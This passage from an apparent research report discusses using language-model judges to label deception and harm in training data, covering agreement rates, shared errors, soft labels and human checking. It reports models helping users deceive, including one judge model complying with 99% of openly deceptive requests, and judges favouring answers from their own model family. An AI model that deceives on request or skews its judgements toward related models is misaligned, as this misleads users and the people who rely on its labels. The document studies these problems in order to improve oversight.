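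The effect can be much larger when the concept is rare. Suppose that in 100,000 passages, 100 are clearly deceptive, 1,000 are unclear and the rest are clearly honest. A judge flags 90 of the deceptive passages, half of the unclear ones and none of the honest ones. Its F1 on the clear cases is a high 0.95, but 500 of its 590 flags, or 85%, are on passages that people could not classify. An anchor would get most of its training signal from those passages.

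*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on software engineering tasks. Two researchers labelled 100 of the responses, agreeing on 92% of one half and 90% of the other. Liu and colleagues kept the disputed cases, which a third researcher settled. Of three judge models, Kimi-K2.6 came closest to the final labels, matching 94 of the 100. With a sample this small, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 88% to 97%. The 94% is also probably a little too high, because Liu and colleagues chose Kimi for doing best on these same responses.

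Still, the agreement on deception is strong, and the design of the tasks helps explain it. In half of them, the user openly asks for something deceptive, such as a report that a failed software release succeeded, and the judge only has to decide whether the model helped. In the other half, the user makes an impossible demand, such as proof that a program has no defects. A response counts as deceptive if the model identifies the problem in its written reasoning but presents the demand as achievable. In both kinds of task, most of the evidence the judge needs is in the text.

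A judge can label deception well without being honest itself. Kimi was also one of the models tested, and by its own labels it complied with 99% of the openly deceptive requests when the user offered no reward and applied no pressure.

### Consistent judges and shared mistakes

A judge model can apply a long policy to every text without the fatigue that affects human annotators. Asad and colleagues' rubric requires ten lines of assessment before each verdict, which few people would write thousands of times. If a developer has a policy that settles most cases, a judge model may well follow it more consistently than a large group of annotators who each remember different parts.

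But labels can be consistent and still be wrong. A judge model that mislabels sarcasm as deception will tend to do so throughout the corpus, so running it twice would not reveal the error.

Comparing a language model's labels with another judge's may not expose its errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with cheaper models built to give verdicts. The judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the cheaper models, even when set to reason more. Both kinds of model may have applied the rules too literally or missed conventions that human raters take for granted, though some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the raters.

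All nine judges on Kohli's panel were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. About half of the shared errors consisted of wrongly deciding that one sentence contradicted another. A developer who treated unanimous verdicts as certain would have accepted many of these errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges also tend to mark another model's wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company or model family. A developer who uses a model to label deception in text from related models could have a similar problem, since the judge may miss a false claim that it also treats as true.

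Training passes these errors on to the model. Madsen and colleagues found that larger versions of their model predicted concepts more accurately, but the labels came from Atlas, so some of the improvement may be closer imitation of Atlas's mistakes. Likewise, with a concept that depends on values, such as harm, a larger model would match the judge's labels more closely, whether or not people agreed with them.

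### Whether models reproduce the spread of human opinion

If a developer wants labels that preserve disagreement between people, a consistent judge is a disadvantage. When four of ten people would flag a guide to opening locks as harmful, a judge that always gives the most common answer labels it harmless every time. Running the judge repeatedly with some randomness would produce a proportion, but this would measure the model's uncertainty, which can be low even for a text that divides people.

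Using several models adds some variety, though probably not enough. Earlier research that Oesterling and colleagues cite found that models disagree less than people do about safety labels. If only one model in ten flagged the lock guide, the soft label would be 0.1 instead of the 0.4 based on people's answers, and the pull toward the anchor would be a quarter as strong.

A developer can instead ask one model to predict how different people would answer. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this for hate speech and offensive language. The method was workable when the prompt contained no labelled examples. They also tried adding examples, chosen in several ways, including by similarity to the new text and by how much annotators had disagreed, but the models then often failed to reproduce the full range of human judgements.

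The examples may have been the wrong kind, since the best systems in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition used earlier labels from the person whose answer they were predicting. On irony, though, even those systems only slightly beat a simple baseline. For now, a developer who needs to know how people disagree about a text has to ask some of them.

### Combining people and judges

Most commonly, a judge labels every passage and people check some of the labels. A small random sample is nearly useless for checking a rare concept. If 0.1% of passages are deceptive, a sample of 50 will usually contain no deceptive passages.

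Sampling flagged and unflagged passages separately is better. Suppose a judge flags 10,000 of a million passages as deceptive, and people check 500 of the flagged ones and 500 of the others. The flagged sample gives a good estimate of how many flags are wrong. But even if people find no deception in the unflagged sample, the true rate among unflagged passages could be as high as 0.6%, which would mean almost 6,000 missed cases. To bring that limit below 600, they would have to check about 5,000 unflagged passages and find no deception.

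**Using several judges.** Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of their three judges flagged it. This protects against one judge's peculiarities, but can produce a policy that nobody chose. Because ShieldGemma hardly ever flags fraud, an answer about fraud in practice counts as unsafe only if both other judges flag it, while an answer about weapons can be flagged by any two of the three. Giving every judge the same policy would avoid this, though the four judges in *Confidently Deceptive* often disagreed even with a shared rubric.

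A developer can save effort by having people label only the texts on which the model judges disagree or are unsure. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports small gains from a cascade, in which one judge passes its doubtful cases to another. People would probably resolve those cases better than a second model does, but they would not see the errors that all the judges make with confidence. The developer should therefore also send them some texts on which the judges agreed.

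There may still be too many disputed texts for people to read. If two judges disagreed on only 0.1% of Atlas's 11 billion chunks, that would leave 11 million to read. At 30 seconds each, they would take one person about 46 years of full-time work. People could instead label a sample, and the developer could train a small annotator on their labels, much as Madsen and colleagues trained one on Mistral's tags.

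**Leaving uncertain items unlabelled** takes no extra work and suits gradient masking or an anchor without repulsion. It suits Steerling-8B less well, because that model's loss, unlike the loss for Atlas's small annotator, counts every unassigned concept as absent.

Most of the uncertain texts may also be of one kind, such as misleading omissions, and that kind would then get almost no labels. If people labelled even a few hundred of these texts, grouped by the kind of deception they might contain, the model would have some examples of each.
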